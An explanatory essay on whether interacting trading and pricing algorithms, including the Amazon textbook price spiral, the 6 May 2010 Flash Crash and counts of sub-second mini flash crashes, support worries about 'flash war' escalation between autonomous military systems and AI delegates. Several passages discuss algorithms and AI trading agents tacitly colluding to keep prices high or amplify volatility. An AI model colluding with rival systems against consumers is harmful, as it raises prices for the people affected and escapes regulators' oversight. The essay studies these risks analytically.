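# Interacting trading and pricing algorithms as evidence on the stability of rivalry between machines

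## Why look to trading and pricing algorithms for evidence about rivalry between machines?

Trading algorithms are computer programs that buy and sell on financial exchanges, and pricing algorithms are programs that set what shops and other sellers charge. Both act for owners who compete with one another, and they have done so for longer and on a larger scale than almost any other rival machines. Their record therefore interests people who want to know what happens when rival companies or states let AI systems act for them and those systems interact.

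There is hardly any direct evidence about rivalry between machines used by states. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study on the website of the US Air Force's Air University, notes that it is hard to research "something that has not yet happened", and that the secrecy around existing weapons makes it harder. The study draws on what scholars know about past crises, while other writers draw on markets.

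### How a large order moves a price

An exchange keeps an order book for each share or contract it lists. The book records the standing offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. The buyers' half of a very small order book might look like this.

| Price offered | Shares wanted |
|---|---|
| $10.00 | 200 |
| $9.99 | 300 |
| $9.97 | 400 |
| $9.90 | 500 |
| $9.70 | 600 |

A trader who wants to sell immediately sends a market order, which trades at whatever prices the book offers. An order to sell 100 shares sells them all at $10.00, and the price does not move. An order to sell 1,000 shares sells 200 at $10.00, 300 at $9.99, 400 at $9.97 and the last 100 at $9.90. The seller gets $9.975 a share on average, and the latest price is 1% lower, although nobody has learned anything new about the company.

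Liquidity is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much. This book is liquid for someone selling 100 shares and rather illiquid for someone selling 1,000. It can also become less liquid in an instant. If the buyers at $9.99 and $9.97 cancel their offers just before the order for 1,000 shares arrives, it pushes the price down to $9.70, a fall of 3%.

Many of the standing offers come from market makers, traders who offer both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices. In this example, a market maker might buy at $10.00 and sell at $10.02, keeping two cents a share. Market makers risk buying just before the price drops, so when heavy selling starts, it is prudent for them to cancel their offers. This removes liquidity when sellers most need it.

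Whether a trader can cancel an offer in time depends on latency, the delay between an event and the trader's order reaching the exchange. If bad news moves the price of a futures contract in Chicago, a market maker in New York whose offer still stands at the old price will lose money to anyone who reaches that offer before the cancellation does. High-frequency trading (HFT) grew out of contests like this one. It profits from reacting within milliseconds or microseconds, and Borch (2017), in *High-frequency trading, algorithmic finance and the Flash Crash*, calls it fully automated and superfast. *The Millisecond Meridian*, a 2026 opinion piece in Fair Observer, cites the Bank for International Settlements and the US Securities and Exchange Commission as finding that algorithms now initiate most orders on the major exchanges. A report for the UK government, *Quantifying instabilities risks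 in subsecond algorithmic trading*, describes the result as "an ecology of competitive trading machines".

In such a market, one program's sale can cause another to cancel its orders. With fewer orders left in the book, the price can fall further, which sets off more sales. This is a feedback loop, in which one algorithm's action triggers another's, which triggers the first again. Feedback loops are the usual explanation for a flash crash, a very fast, deep fall in price that largely reverses soon afterwards. The best-known flash crash happened in US markets on 6 May 2010.

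### What a pricing algorithm does

The owner of a fuel station can check competitors' prices each morning and change the sign by hand. A pricing algorithm sets the price using data such as rivals' current prices, the wholesale cost, the time of day and how much fuel is left in the tanks. Some algorithms follow a fixed rule, such as "one cent below the cheapest station nearby, but never less than three cents above cost". Others learn by trying different prices, recording the profit from each and moving towards the most profitable ones. An online shop can use an algorithm to reprice every product it stocks many times a day.

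Fixed pricing rules can produce bad results when they interact. On 18 April 2011, the price of a textbook on insect genetics, *The Making of a Fly*, passed $23.6 million on Amazon. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* describes the rules that the two booksellers' programs were following. One set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first's, just low enough to be the cheaper copy. The product of the two factors is about 1.268, so each full round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a price climbs from $100 to $23.6 million in about 52 rounds. If the product had been a little below 1, the same programs would have cut the price every round instead. Both programs followed their owners' instructions, and neither owner had set a maximum price.

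### From flash crash to flash war

The worry about states starts from an older idea, the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to be safer make others less safe and provoke a response. For example, a state might install interceptors that fire without human approval because incoming missiles leave no time to ask for it. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the software will only ever defend, so it speeds up its own weapons, and both end up with less time to think. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) explains that autonomy makes such doubts hard to settle because it is largely a matter of software, and a weapon that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one under remote control. The paper also quotes Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate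 authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

A flash war is a conflict that escalates through interacting military systems faster than people can stop it, whereas a security dilemma can build up over years with no machines involved. In Altmann and Sauer's example of a flash war, two swarms of armed drones face each other at close range during a political crisis. One side's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame. With a split second to evade or strike back, it strikes, and the other side's software returns fire.

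The phrase had appeared in print by April 2015, in the same Defense One article that described the Amazon spiral. Velez-Green (2015), a research intern at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote the article for the opening of a United Nations debate on autonomous weapons. He discussed the spiral and the 2010 crash alongside a near miss from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the new system and did not pass the alert to his superiors. Velez-Green concluded that a person in the decision-making process can act as a circuit breaker.

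Velez-Green's fullest scenario of a flash war takes place between computer networks. Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's automatic defences trace the intrusion and attack A's systems, A's defences do the same in return, and rising volumes trip thresholds that widen the retaliation. He adds that people who noticed this would still struggle to end it, because whichever country stopped first would be open to attack by the other. The comparison with markets is weaker here, because a trader who switches off a program during a crash protects himself and leaves those who still need to sell worse off, while a country that switches off its defences during an attack endangers itself.

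Paul Scharre, who directed the CNAS initiative where Velez-Green worked, supplied a theory in CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that in a complex system whose parts affect each other quickly and with little slack, some accidents are bound to happen eventually, and designers cannot foresee which. Altmann and Sauer then answered the charge that all this was only theory by presenting the Amazon spiral and the 2010 crash as evidence that runaway interactions between algorithms already occur in civilian life. But they noted that international politics, unlike an exchange, has no authority above the participants that can enforce common rules. Scharre made the same point in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), and his book *Army of None* has a whole part titled "Flash War".

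The term has since spread and is now used more loosely. A story in the US National Defense University's military journal (NDU Press, 2018) imagines a "flash war" between the United States and China in 2024, in which neither side has fully autonomous weapons and national leaders themselves authorise the nuclear exchange. It is a flash war because the technology rushes them into it in under two hours. The comparison with the 2010 crash also appears in general surveys of AI risk, including *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022), *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). This repetition adds little evidence, because much of the early work came out of one think tank and the retellings disagree about the crash itself. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* attributes it to trading algorithms without enough oversight. A more recent essay, the Center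 for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, names high-frequency trading algorithms as the primary drivers but, later in the same paragraph, calls the definitive cause elusive.

In that essay, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton also argue that if algorithms could run out of control in a closely regulated market, where their behaviour should be fairly easy to predict, then military systems could do so more readily on a battlefield. This seems right about any single encounter, but it ignores how often encounters happen, since trading programs meet constantly and hostile military systems, so far, seldom do. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) is more optimistic. It argues that autonomous systems might shorten the time for decisions in a war, but might also lengthen it, partly by making military communications harder to disrupt, and so make nuclear escalation less likely.

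### Two opposed readings

So far, markets have served as a warning about instability. On this reading, programs that each behave sensibly can together produce an outcome none of their owners wanted, before anyone steps in.

Pricing algorithms have also led to a nearly opposite reading. Two fuel stations across the road from each other would both earn more if both kept their prices high, yet each could gain for a day by undercutting the other. If each expects the other to match any cut within minutes, neither has a reason to cut. Rivals who keep prices above the competitive level in this way, without any agreement or communication, are engaged in tacit collusion, and economists have seen simple learning programs arrive at it in simulations. Drivers pay more as a result, so regulators regard it as harmful. For the sellers, though, it is cooperation between rivals who have no reason to trust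 each other, which is roughly what one would hope for from two states that are each tempted to grab a short-lived military lead. On this cooperation reading, rival AI delegates (AI systems that act for a person, firm or state in dealings with others) might settle into restraint by themselves.

Financial officials now warn that AI trading could bring both collusion and volatility. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, listed collusion, market manipulation and severe volatility among its dangers, as CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports. A few days earlier Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had warned that AI trading agents could collude and amplify volatility, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The two outcomes may be compatible. Knowledge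 at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents research on how AI speculators could coordinate against investors who chase rising prices, in which case cooperation among some machines would make the market fragile.

### What kind of evidence markets can give

Markets are arguably a natural experiment on rivalry between machines, meaning a situation that researchers did not arrange but that lets them study causes almost as if they had. Trading and pricing programs interact repeatedly, so researchers can count how often things go wrong instead of arguing from a single disaster. Exchanges record orders and trades with precise times, and many sellers post their prices publicly. The programs also belong to real rivals with their own money at stake, whereas in a simulation the same researcher usually writes the programs on both sides.

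Trading programs mostly do what they are instructed to do, which makes the record easier to interpret. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, quotes the analyst Lawrence Pingree as saying that "Computers do what they're told" about the 2012 failure of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost hundreds of millions of dollars because of its own faulty software. When programs that follow their instructions cause a crash, the fault lies in the instructions or in how they combine. An AI delegate might also misread its instructions or depart from them, and the older market record contains few failures of that kind.

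That record also comes largely from programs much simpler than today's AI. In April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found that finance had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, though it expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, which quotes the finding, is by a hydrologist with no trading experience who built a working system with an AI coding tool. He argues that regulators are watching the banks while thousands of amateurs deploy agents that run on the same few models. If he is right, newer evidence will accumulate quickly, but it will come first from small prediction markets rather than large exchanges.

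Markets also differ from military and AI rivalries in their stakes and participants. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* contrasts the 2010 crash, after which prices largely recovered, with a war, which could do lasting damage. Competing traders all benefit from a working market, an everyday interest that opposing armies don't share. Sellers' programs should reach a tacit understanding more easily than military systems, because prices are public and the programs interact constantly, while military systems have limited information about each other and rarely interact. But a few states that know exactly whom they face may find restraint easier than thousands of anonymous traders do. Companies racing to build AI make their main decisions over months, so a crash that takes minutes may be better evidence about the systems they deploy than about the race itself.

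## Did algorithms cause the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010?

Writers on flash war rely heavily on the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon the main US share indices, already down on the day, fell by about another 5% in five minutes and regained most of that loss within the next ten. The fall briefly erased $862 billion of market value, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses*.

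The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which the staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published almost five months after the crash. The CFTC oversees futures markets, and the SEC oversees share trading. Most later research builds on the report or disputes it.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

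The crash started in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders use it to bet on the whole stock market, or to insure against a fall in it, without trading hundreds of separate shares. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that day.

Investors were nervous before anything unusual happened. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, attributed this largely to worsening economic news from Europe. Early SEC figures (2010) give the falls from the previous day's close, with times in Eastern Time.

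| Time | E-mini futures | S&P 500 fund | Dow Jones index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | −1.78% | −1.81% | −1.51% |
| 2:40 | −4.43% | −4.45% | −3.91% |
| 2:45–2:47 | −9.18% | −10.12% | −9.16% |
| 3:00 | −5.12% | −5.05% | −5.00% |
| 4:00 | −3.48% | −3.37% | −3.26% |

Buyers had also been leaving. In his account of the inquiry, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), SEC official Gregg Berman said that standing offers to buy in the E-mini order book fell from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon. Offers within about 0.1% of the current price stayed steady, so a trader who watched only those would not have noticed the decline.

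At 2:32 a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The staffs did not name the group, but Colin Barr (2010) had already identified it as Waddell & Reed in *Last week’s flash crash catalyzed by one firm?*. The firm said it was only hedging, meaning that a gain on the futures would offset a loss on the shares it held. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

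Other traders, including HFT firms, market makers and arbitrageurs, absorbed the selling at first. Arbitrageurs buy an asset where it is cheap and sell its equivalent where it is more expensive. In this case they bought E-minis and sold shares, or a fund that tracks the S&P 500, which spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) calculated from exchange records that the E-mini fell 5.1% between 2:32:00 and 2:45:28. Together with the SEC's table, this implies that nearly all of the fall came after 2:40. By 2:40 there were offers to buy only 15,000 contracts, and by 2:45 only about 1,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they had almost returned to their level before the drop.

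Many individual shares had not yet reached their lowest prices. Some small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price drops to a set level. As prices fell, these orders reached the market when few buyers remained. Some could be filled only against stub quotes, placeholder offers at prices such as one cent, which market makers posted because the rules required them to always quote a price. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, were among those that collapsed. A few prices rose instead, and one trade in the auction house Sotheby's went through at $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Retail customers' sell orders accounted for at least half of the cancelled share volume, according to a passage from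 the staffs' findings that Themis Trading, a brokerage, quoted on its blog.

Firms that had stopped buying told the inquiry that prices were moving too fast, or that they had hit internal limits on risk and losses. Many suspected that the data were faulty, in which case they could not safely trade, and they did not necessarily want to trade even if the data were right. Berman's example was Procter & Gamble, which was down 23% one minute and 36% the next. He estimated that about $25 million of buying would have been enough to stop the further slide, but nobody stepped in. The withdrawal was partly automatic and partly a decision by people who did not trust the data.

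### Why the program sold faster as the market fell

The sell program used trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. It was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, which meant 900 contracts after a minute of 10,000 and 3,600 after a minute of 40,000. Completing the order at that rate required about 833,000 contracts to trade across the whole market. Over the three previous days the E-mini had traded about 2.4 million contracts a day, or some 5,900 a minute in the hours that researchers studied. At that pace the sale would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes, but it took about twenty minutes.

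Volume had risen because other traders were passing contracts around. An HFT program that buys from the fund holds the contract only briefly before selling it to another HFT program, which sells it on again. Each of these trades counts towards the volume that sets the fund's next sale, creating a feedback loop whose strength depends on how many trades follow from each contract the fund sells. With five such trades, the fund's program would settle at about 1.8 times the sales that outside trading alone would have produced. With more than eleven, 9% of the resulting volume would exceed the original sale, and the program's sales would grow every minute even without outside trading. The real figure is hard to know, since frightened traders were also adding volume independently. But even a loop too weak to sustain its own growth could do harm when only a few thousand offers to buy were left in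 the book.

The staffs called this rapid passing-around "hot potato" trading. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, HFT firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but increased their holdings by only about 200. Varma objected in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* that the staffs had not explained why firms desperate to get rid of contracts would finish with more. A plausible answer is that they weren't desperate. Programs that constantly buy and sell while keeping their holdings close to zero will trade a great deal with one another whenever the price moves, so volume can rise without any panic.

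The same fund group had run a sale of at least this size within the previous year. That time, it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, the CFTC and SEC staffs noted. The order's size alone was therefore not enough to cause a crash. But the earlier sale probably also met a calmer market, so the comparison can't show that the lack of price and time limits on 6 May fully explains the different outcomes.

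### What high-frequency traders did

In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of the US retail financial advisers questioned named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as primary contributors to the volatility of 6 May. The most detailed test of this belief is the paper by Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, which went through several drafts from 2010 onwards. Regulators drew part of their account of the futures market from its first version, so the paper and the official findings are not independent evidence.

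Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues published the final version of their study in the Journal of Finance in 2017. It used the CFTC's confidential audit trail, which records the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade, and covered more than 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the first three days, usually ended the day with a position no larger than 5% of its trading volume, and stayed close to that position from minute to minute. They labelled the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. Both labels were based on the three days before the crash, so unusual behaviour on 6 May could not remove an account from its group.

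The 16 accounts made up about 34% of trading volume before the crash and 29% on the day. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers' never exceeded 1,500. While prices were falling, longer-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. This is close to the 35,000 contracts that the fund's program sold in the same minutes, which suggests that longer-term buying and selling would have roughly balanced without the program. The intermediaries could not have held that many contracts. Traders who were probably selling shares at the same time bought most of the excess.

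Kirilenko and colleagues then checked, second by second, how the holdings of each group moved with the price. On normal days the HFT accounts tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. This relationship hardly changed while prices were falling during the crash, but the Market Makers' relationship changed significantly. Their main reason for concluding that HFT did not set off the crash is that the programs kept trading as they did on other days, and the exceptional event was the large sale.

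The everyday trading of HFT accounts did some harm, however. Suppose 100 contracts remain on offer at the best price and the price is about to rise. A fast program buys them and then offers contracts at the new, higher price, so slower traders pay more. HFT accounts normally made about 34% of the purchases that took up a standing offer, but about 58% of those among the last 100 contracts before a price rise. The pattern was similar for price falls, and it also held on 6 May. In a calm market this moves prices slightly sooner, but in a sell-off it uses up the last buy orders at each price just as other sellers need them.

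In their 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that HFT "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the journal version they make no causal claim from the second-by-second results. They report only that the HFT accounts sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause and that significant further price falls coincided with these sales. The evidence that HFT worsened the crash is therefore weaker than the evidence that it did not start it. In the draft they also acknowledged that they could not estimate the cost that fast traders impose on market makers, because the CFTC had closed academic access to the data. Their records contained only completed trades, so they could not see the cancellations that emptied the order book.

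Berman found similarly mixed behaviour in shares. Seventeen HFT firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar volume, their usual share. About half of their orders took liquidity and half supplied it. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 p.m. they moved from roughly neutral to net selling, in line with the rest of the market, and afterwards they traded much less. He concluded that they had not directly caused the wave of selling but had joined it as prices fell.

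### Nanex's case against the official account

The best-known dissent came from Nanex, a market-data company founded by Eric Hunsader, a critic of high-frequency trading. Waddell & Reed gave Nanex its trading records, which Barclays certified as authentic. Nanex concluded that Waddell & Reed did most of its selling after the crash, during the rebound, and that its program had been "very well behaved", ai-CIO reported. Waddell & Reed had reason to want this result, because its share price had dropped more than 20% since the crash, but nobody seems to have challenged the records.

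According to the regulators' staffs, the program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and the other 40,000 afterwards. Nanex hardly disputes this timing, but it disputes that the first 35,000 caused the crash. It held that the program added liquidity, because the program never sold at the price buyers were already offering but posted its own offers to sell and waited for buyers. In Nanex's account, the HFT firms did the aggressive selling.

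A later study of the seller's data supports only part of this. In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders and half were limit orders, which trade only at a stated price or better. According to a conclusion quoted on Themis Trading's blog, evidently from the same study, the seller's trades did not directly cause any of the steep drops before the pause, but 300 milliseconds after those trades others sold heavily and the price fell sharply. This fits Berman's view that the order changed the behaviour of other traders over several minutes. Even a seller who waits for buyers leaves them holding contracts, and if they are HFT programs limited to small holdings, they will soon sell too.

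Nanex also proposed its own trigger. According to Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash*, the firm said that at 2:42 someone sold $125 million of E-minis and, almost at the same instant, more than $100 million of exchange-traded funds. The E-mini sale was about 2,300 contracts, which is a lot for a book containing offers for fewer than 15,000. It could well have started the steepest part of the fall, but it cannot explain why so few offers were left, because most of them had gone before 2:40.

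Nanex also suspected that delayed data played a part. It found that price quotes from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) were arriving late but carried time stamps that made them look current. Because the market was falling, the old prices looked attractive to sellers, so sell orders flowed to the NYSE and overloaded it, according to Benefits Canada's *Did Order Stuffing Cause Flash Crash?*. The exchange admitted the delays to Flood, in *NYSE Confirms Price Reporting Delays That Contributed to the Flash Crash*. Nanex suspected "quote stuffing", in which a trader floods an exchange with orders and cancels them to slow others down.

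Berman answered that most firms that supply liquidity get prices directly from the exchanges, not through the delayed public feed, and that the inquiry had found no support for quote stuffing as the cause. He also said that the inquiry had worked mostly with minute-by-minute data and might have missed events within a minute, which is where Nanex was looking. The order of events is a stronger argument against Nanex's explanation. The shortage of buyers appeared first in futures and then in shares, and E-minis trade on a single exchange in Chicago. A delay in New York's share prices might have made the second stage worse by increasing traders' distrust of the prices on their screens, but it probably did not cause the first.

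### Other explanations against the clock

The early suspicion that a mistyped order for Procter & Gamble shares caused the crash did not last, because the E-mini had already fallen a long way when those shares plunged.

CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, argued that its market had held up better than the stock market. From about 2:45 to 2:50, the E-mini's price range within each minute was as little as a fifth of the main S&P 500 fund's, which CME Group took as a sign of a deeper order book. The figure is compatible with the regulators' account. Those minutes fall mostly after the five-second pause, when futures were recovering and shares were still in trouble, so the figure is weak evidence about the fall before the pause.

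Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara proposed that the crash had its origins earlier in the day, when order flow became "toxic" for market makers, meaning that they kept buying from people with better information and so kept losing money. They estimated toxicity by dividing trading into blocks of equal volume and averaging the imbalance between buying and selling over recent blocks. If sellers initiate 70% of the volume in a block and buyers initiate 30%, the imbalance is 0.4. The average was abnormally high in the hours before the crash.

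This matches the order book, which had lost over half of its buy orders before the fund's program began. The measure explains why a large sale at 2:32 was dangerous, but a warning that lasts for hours cannot explain why the price plunged at 2:40. One-sided trading can also come from worried investors with no special information, so the measure doesn't establish that informed traders were driving out the market makers.

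Menkveld and Yueshen offer an explanation that fits the timing. They argue that the link between the E-mini and the S&P 500 exchange-traded fund may have broken down during the crash. Arbitrageurs had been the largest buyers of the mutual fund's E-mini contracts. If they could no longer reliably sell shares against their purchases, they would have had to stop buying just when the intermediaries could take on no more contracts. US authorities later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing E-mini sell orders he never meant to fill, which may have added to the selling pressure.

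### One instruction and many programs

The clearest fault was in the instructions people gave the fund's sell program. They made 9% of volume its only guide and, like the two booksellers on Amazon, set no limit on price. A rule to stop selling after a 2% drop would have broken the loop between volume and sales. People also chose to start such a large sale in a falling market with few buyers.

Other firms' programs turned that instruction into a crash. HFT programs with small holdings passed contracts to one another, which raised the volume that the fund's program was following. Arbitrage spread the selling to New York, where firms reached risk limits or grew worried and withdrew the bids that would have absorbed it. None of these steps required a malfunction, and on an ordinary day the same behaviour would probably have caused little trouble. This part of the afternoon does support the worry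 behind the idea of a flash war.

The Flash Crash was a poor example of escalation between rivals, though, because the fund was not competing with the HFT firms and they weren't retaliating against it. It was also fairly slow for machines, whereas the swarms in Altmann and Sauer's scenario have a split second to act. The program sold for about eight minutes before the steep fall and for five more during it, so a person at the fund who was watching the price could have switched the program off.

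## How often do sub-second price crashes happen, and what do the counts prove?

After the Flash Crash, Nanex searched its records of US share trading for similar but smaller and faster events and found thousands. Together they seem to be much stronger evidence about machines than the Flash Crash alone, but that depends on what Nanex counted.

Nanex's rule identifies price moves of at least 0.8% in one direction, over about ten trades or more, within 1.5 seconds. Researchers call such a move an ultrafast extreme event, or a mini flash crash when the price falls and a spike when it rises. To count as a crash, a $50 share would have to fall at least 40 cents without ticking up. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) gives the example of Goldman Sachs on 7 October 2008. Its share price fell $1.89, or 1.6%, over 58 trades in less than 400 milliseconds, then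 immediately returned to its earlier level.

The rule does not require the price to recover, so it also counts moves that last. Its threshold is the same in calm and volatile markets, so the count rises whenever prices swing more, for whatever reason. The time limit excludes slower moves, including the E-mini's fall on 6 May 2010, which took minutes.

### What happens inside an event

Neil Johnson, a physicist at the University of Miami, published the best-known count in *Scientific Reports* in 2013 with colleagues including Eric Hunsader of Nanex. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes between January 2006 and February 2011, according to the university's press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013). The number rose sharply as their duration fell below the time a person needs to react, which is about a second for most people. Even a chess grandmaster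 takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that he is in trouble.

Johnson and colleagues concluded that below this limit the market abruptly becomes all-machine, and conventional theories no longer apply. They attributed the events to many ultrafast trading programs acting the same way at once, and ruled out regulations and mistaken trades as causes.

The short duration of these crashes is weaker evidence of a feedback loop between algorithms than it seems. An exchange's computers would carry out the trades just as quickly if a person typed in one very large order, and each standing offer that the order met would count as a separate trade. To tell a feedback loop from a single large order, researchers have to examine what happened within each event.

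Golub and colleagues examined the 5,140 events in September, October and November 2008 and May 2010, four of the most volatile months in the period. They traced most of them to a US rule that bars an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed at another exchange. The rule protects only the best price on each exchange, not the offers behind it.

Suppose buyers on Exchange A want 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.95 and 100 at $9.90, while buyers on Exchange B want 100 at $10.00 and 5,000 at $9.99. A trader in a hurry to sell 400 shares can send 300 to A and 100 to B, marking both as intermarket sweep orders. Each exchange then fills its order immediately without checking prices elsewhere, because the sender's orders already cover the best bid on every exchange. The 300 shares sent to A sell at $10.00, $9.95 and $9.90, although buyers on B would have paid $9.99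 for the last 200. One trader's orders have moved the price on A down 1% without a second algorithm having to react.

Intermarket sweep orders began 67.85% of the events that Golub and colleagues studied. Another 4.64% began when an exchange sent part of an order elsewhere to satisfy the rule and filled the rest from its own book. They could not classify the remaining 27.51%. The average event lasted 413 milliseconds and moved the price by 2.45% over about 19 trades.

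This is good evidence that regulation contributed to the events, but it does not rule out a role for trading algorithms. The classification relies on the marks attached to trades, and public records do not show who sent the orders, so several programs racing each other could produce the same record as one impatient seller. Golub and colleagues thought HFT firms were probably responsible, since ordinary investors cannot send these orders. In 38% of the events, the best displayed offers also disappeared before anyone traded against them, which suggests that other traders were cancelling. Researchers also disagree about whether splitting trade between exchanges is to blame. *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events* (Desagre, Laly and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of Spanish and Italian shares by Félez-Viñas, who found that this fragmentation reduced the number of events and sped up recovery.

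Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, tested the big-order explanation differently. They found 5,529 events in S&P 500 shares that traded continuously through 2007 and 2008, and looked for the largest single jump in the best price on offer during each event. They reasoned that one big market order would produce one big jump, while a series of small orders from reacting programs would produce many small ones. A single order moved the price by at least 0.5% in 57% of the crashes and 60% of the spikes. In 40% of the crashes and 45% of the spikes, a single order was enough to meet the 0.8% threshold.

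Their data had time stamps only to the nearest second, so they spread the trades evenly within each second and widened Nanex's window to two seconds. They also attributed every large jump to a market order, although cancelling the best offer can cause one too. The 60% figure could therefore be somewhat too high. Even if it is right, a program can place a large order as easily as a person can, and feedback could still explain many of the other 40%.

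"Large" here also describes the effect on the price, and an order of ordinary size can move the price a lot when the order book is sparse. Goldman Sachs had 124 events in 2008, while Apple had nine. Braun and colleagues point out that Goldman's order book had many empty price levels, while Apple's was densely filled.

Data with finer time stamps support this emphasis on liquidity. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) studied 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 100, mostly from the same companies, in 2021. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened on average before an event, and the biggest jumps tended to follow periods of little trading. Most events came just after the main session opened at 9:30 a.m. or just after it closed at 4:00 p.m., when traders cancel many offers.

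Henrichs and colleagues concluded that it makes little difference whether the traders are HFT programs, other algorithms or people, because anyone can cancel an offer or send a market order. This is plausible, but they had no data on who traded. They relied instead on finding similar patterns in years when fast traders had different shares of the market.

### How often the price comes back

Both studies by this University of Duisburg-Essen group measured recovery as the distance the price has come back divided by the distance it moved during the event. If a share falls from $50 to $49 and then trades at $49.80, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means full recovery, and a negative ratio means the price has kept moving in the same direction.

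In the 2007–08 data, about a quarter of events had almost fully recovered after a single trade. Fewer than 40% recovered completely within 100 trades, and about 30% recovered less than a fifth of the move. The 2014 and 2021 data show a similar pattern, in which the first 50 to 100 trades determine whether a price recovers almost completely or only partly. Spikes recovered less well than crashes in 2021, perhaps because traders expected a rising market to keep rising.

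Johnson's paper took rapid recovery as a sign that outside news had not caused the events. That reasoning works for a price that bounces back after one trade, but less well for the roughly 30% that hardly recover, some of which may be ordinary price changes that happened quickly. However, one hundred trades can pass in seconds in a popular share, so some of these prices may have recovered later.

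A price recovery can also hide damage to the market. Golub and colleagues found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices on the affected exchange averaged 1.32% in the minute after an event, up from 0.46% in the minute before. Trading in that minute therefore cost more on average, whether or not the price had recovered.

### From counts to rates

Johnson counted 18,520 events over about 1,280 trading days, or about 14 a day across thousands of shares. The release gives no exact number of shares, but if it was 4,000, the average share had an event roughly once in 13 months. The other studies allow a firmer calculation of events per share per trading day.

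| Study | Shares and period | Events | Events per share per trading day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | 478 large US shares, 2007–08 | 5,529 | 0.023 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 US shares, 2014 | 526 | 0.021 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 US shares, 2021 | 1,461 | 0.058 |
| The same, without American Airlines on 28 January | 100 US shares, 2021 | 1,017 | 0.040 |

The rate of events hardly changed between the financial crisis and 2014, although the raw counts make them look ten times rarer. With the two-second window that Braun and colleagues used, the 2014 rate is 0.023, the same as in the earlier period. The match is partly luck, since the earlier years include a crisis and the later sample includes only heavily traded shares.

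A rate of 0.021 means one event per share about every 48 trading days. Each event lasts at most 1.5 seconds, so the 526 events together took up at most about one second in every 750,000 that the 100 shares traded.

The events are also spread unevenly across stocks and over time, which averages hide. On 28 January 2021, American Airlines alone had 444 events, 30% of that year's total. Henrichs and colleagues link the surge to a short squeeze, in which investors who had bet on a lower price must buy shares as the price rises, pushing it higher. In 2007–08, Morgan Stanley had 717 events, more than one per trading day on average, while the average maker of food or household goods had about three in the two years. Over the four months that Golub and colleagues picked, there were about 62 events a day, compared with about 11 a day in the rest of Johnson's period. If hundreds of events share one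 cause, such as a financial crisis, they are closer to one piece of evidence about machines than to hundreds.

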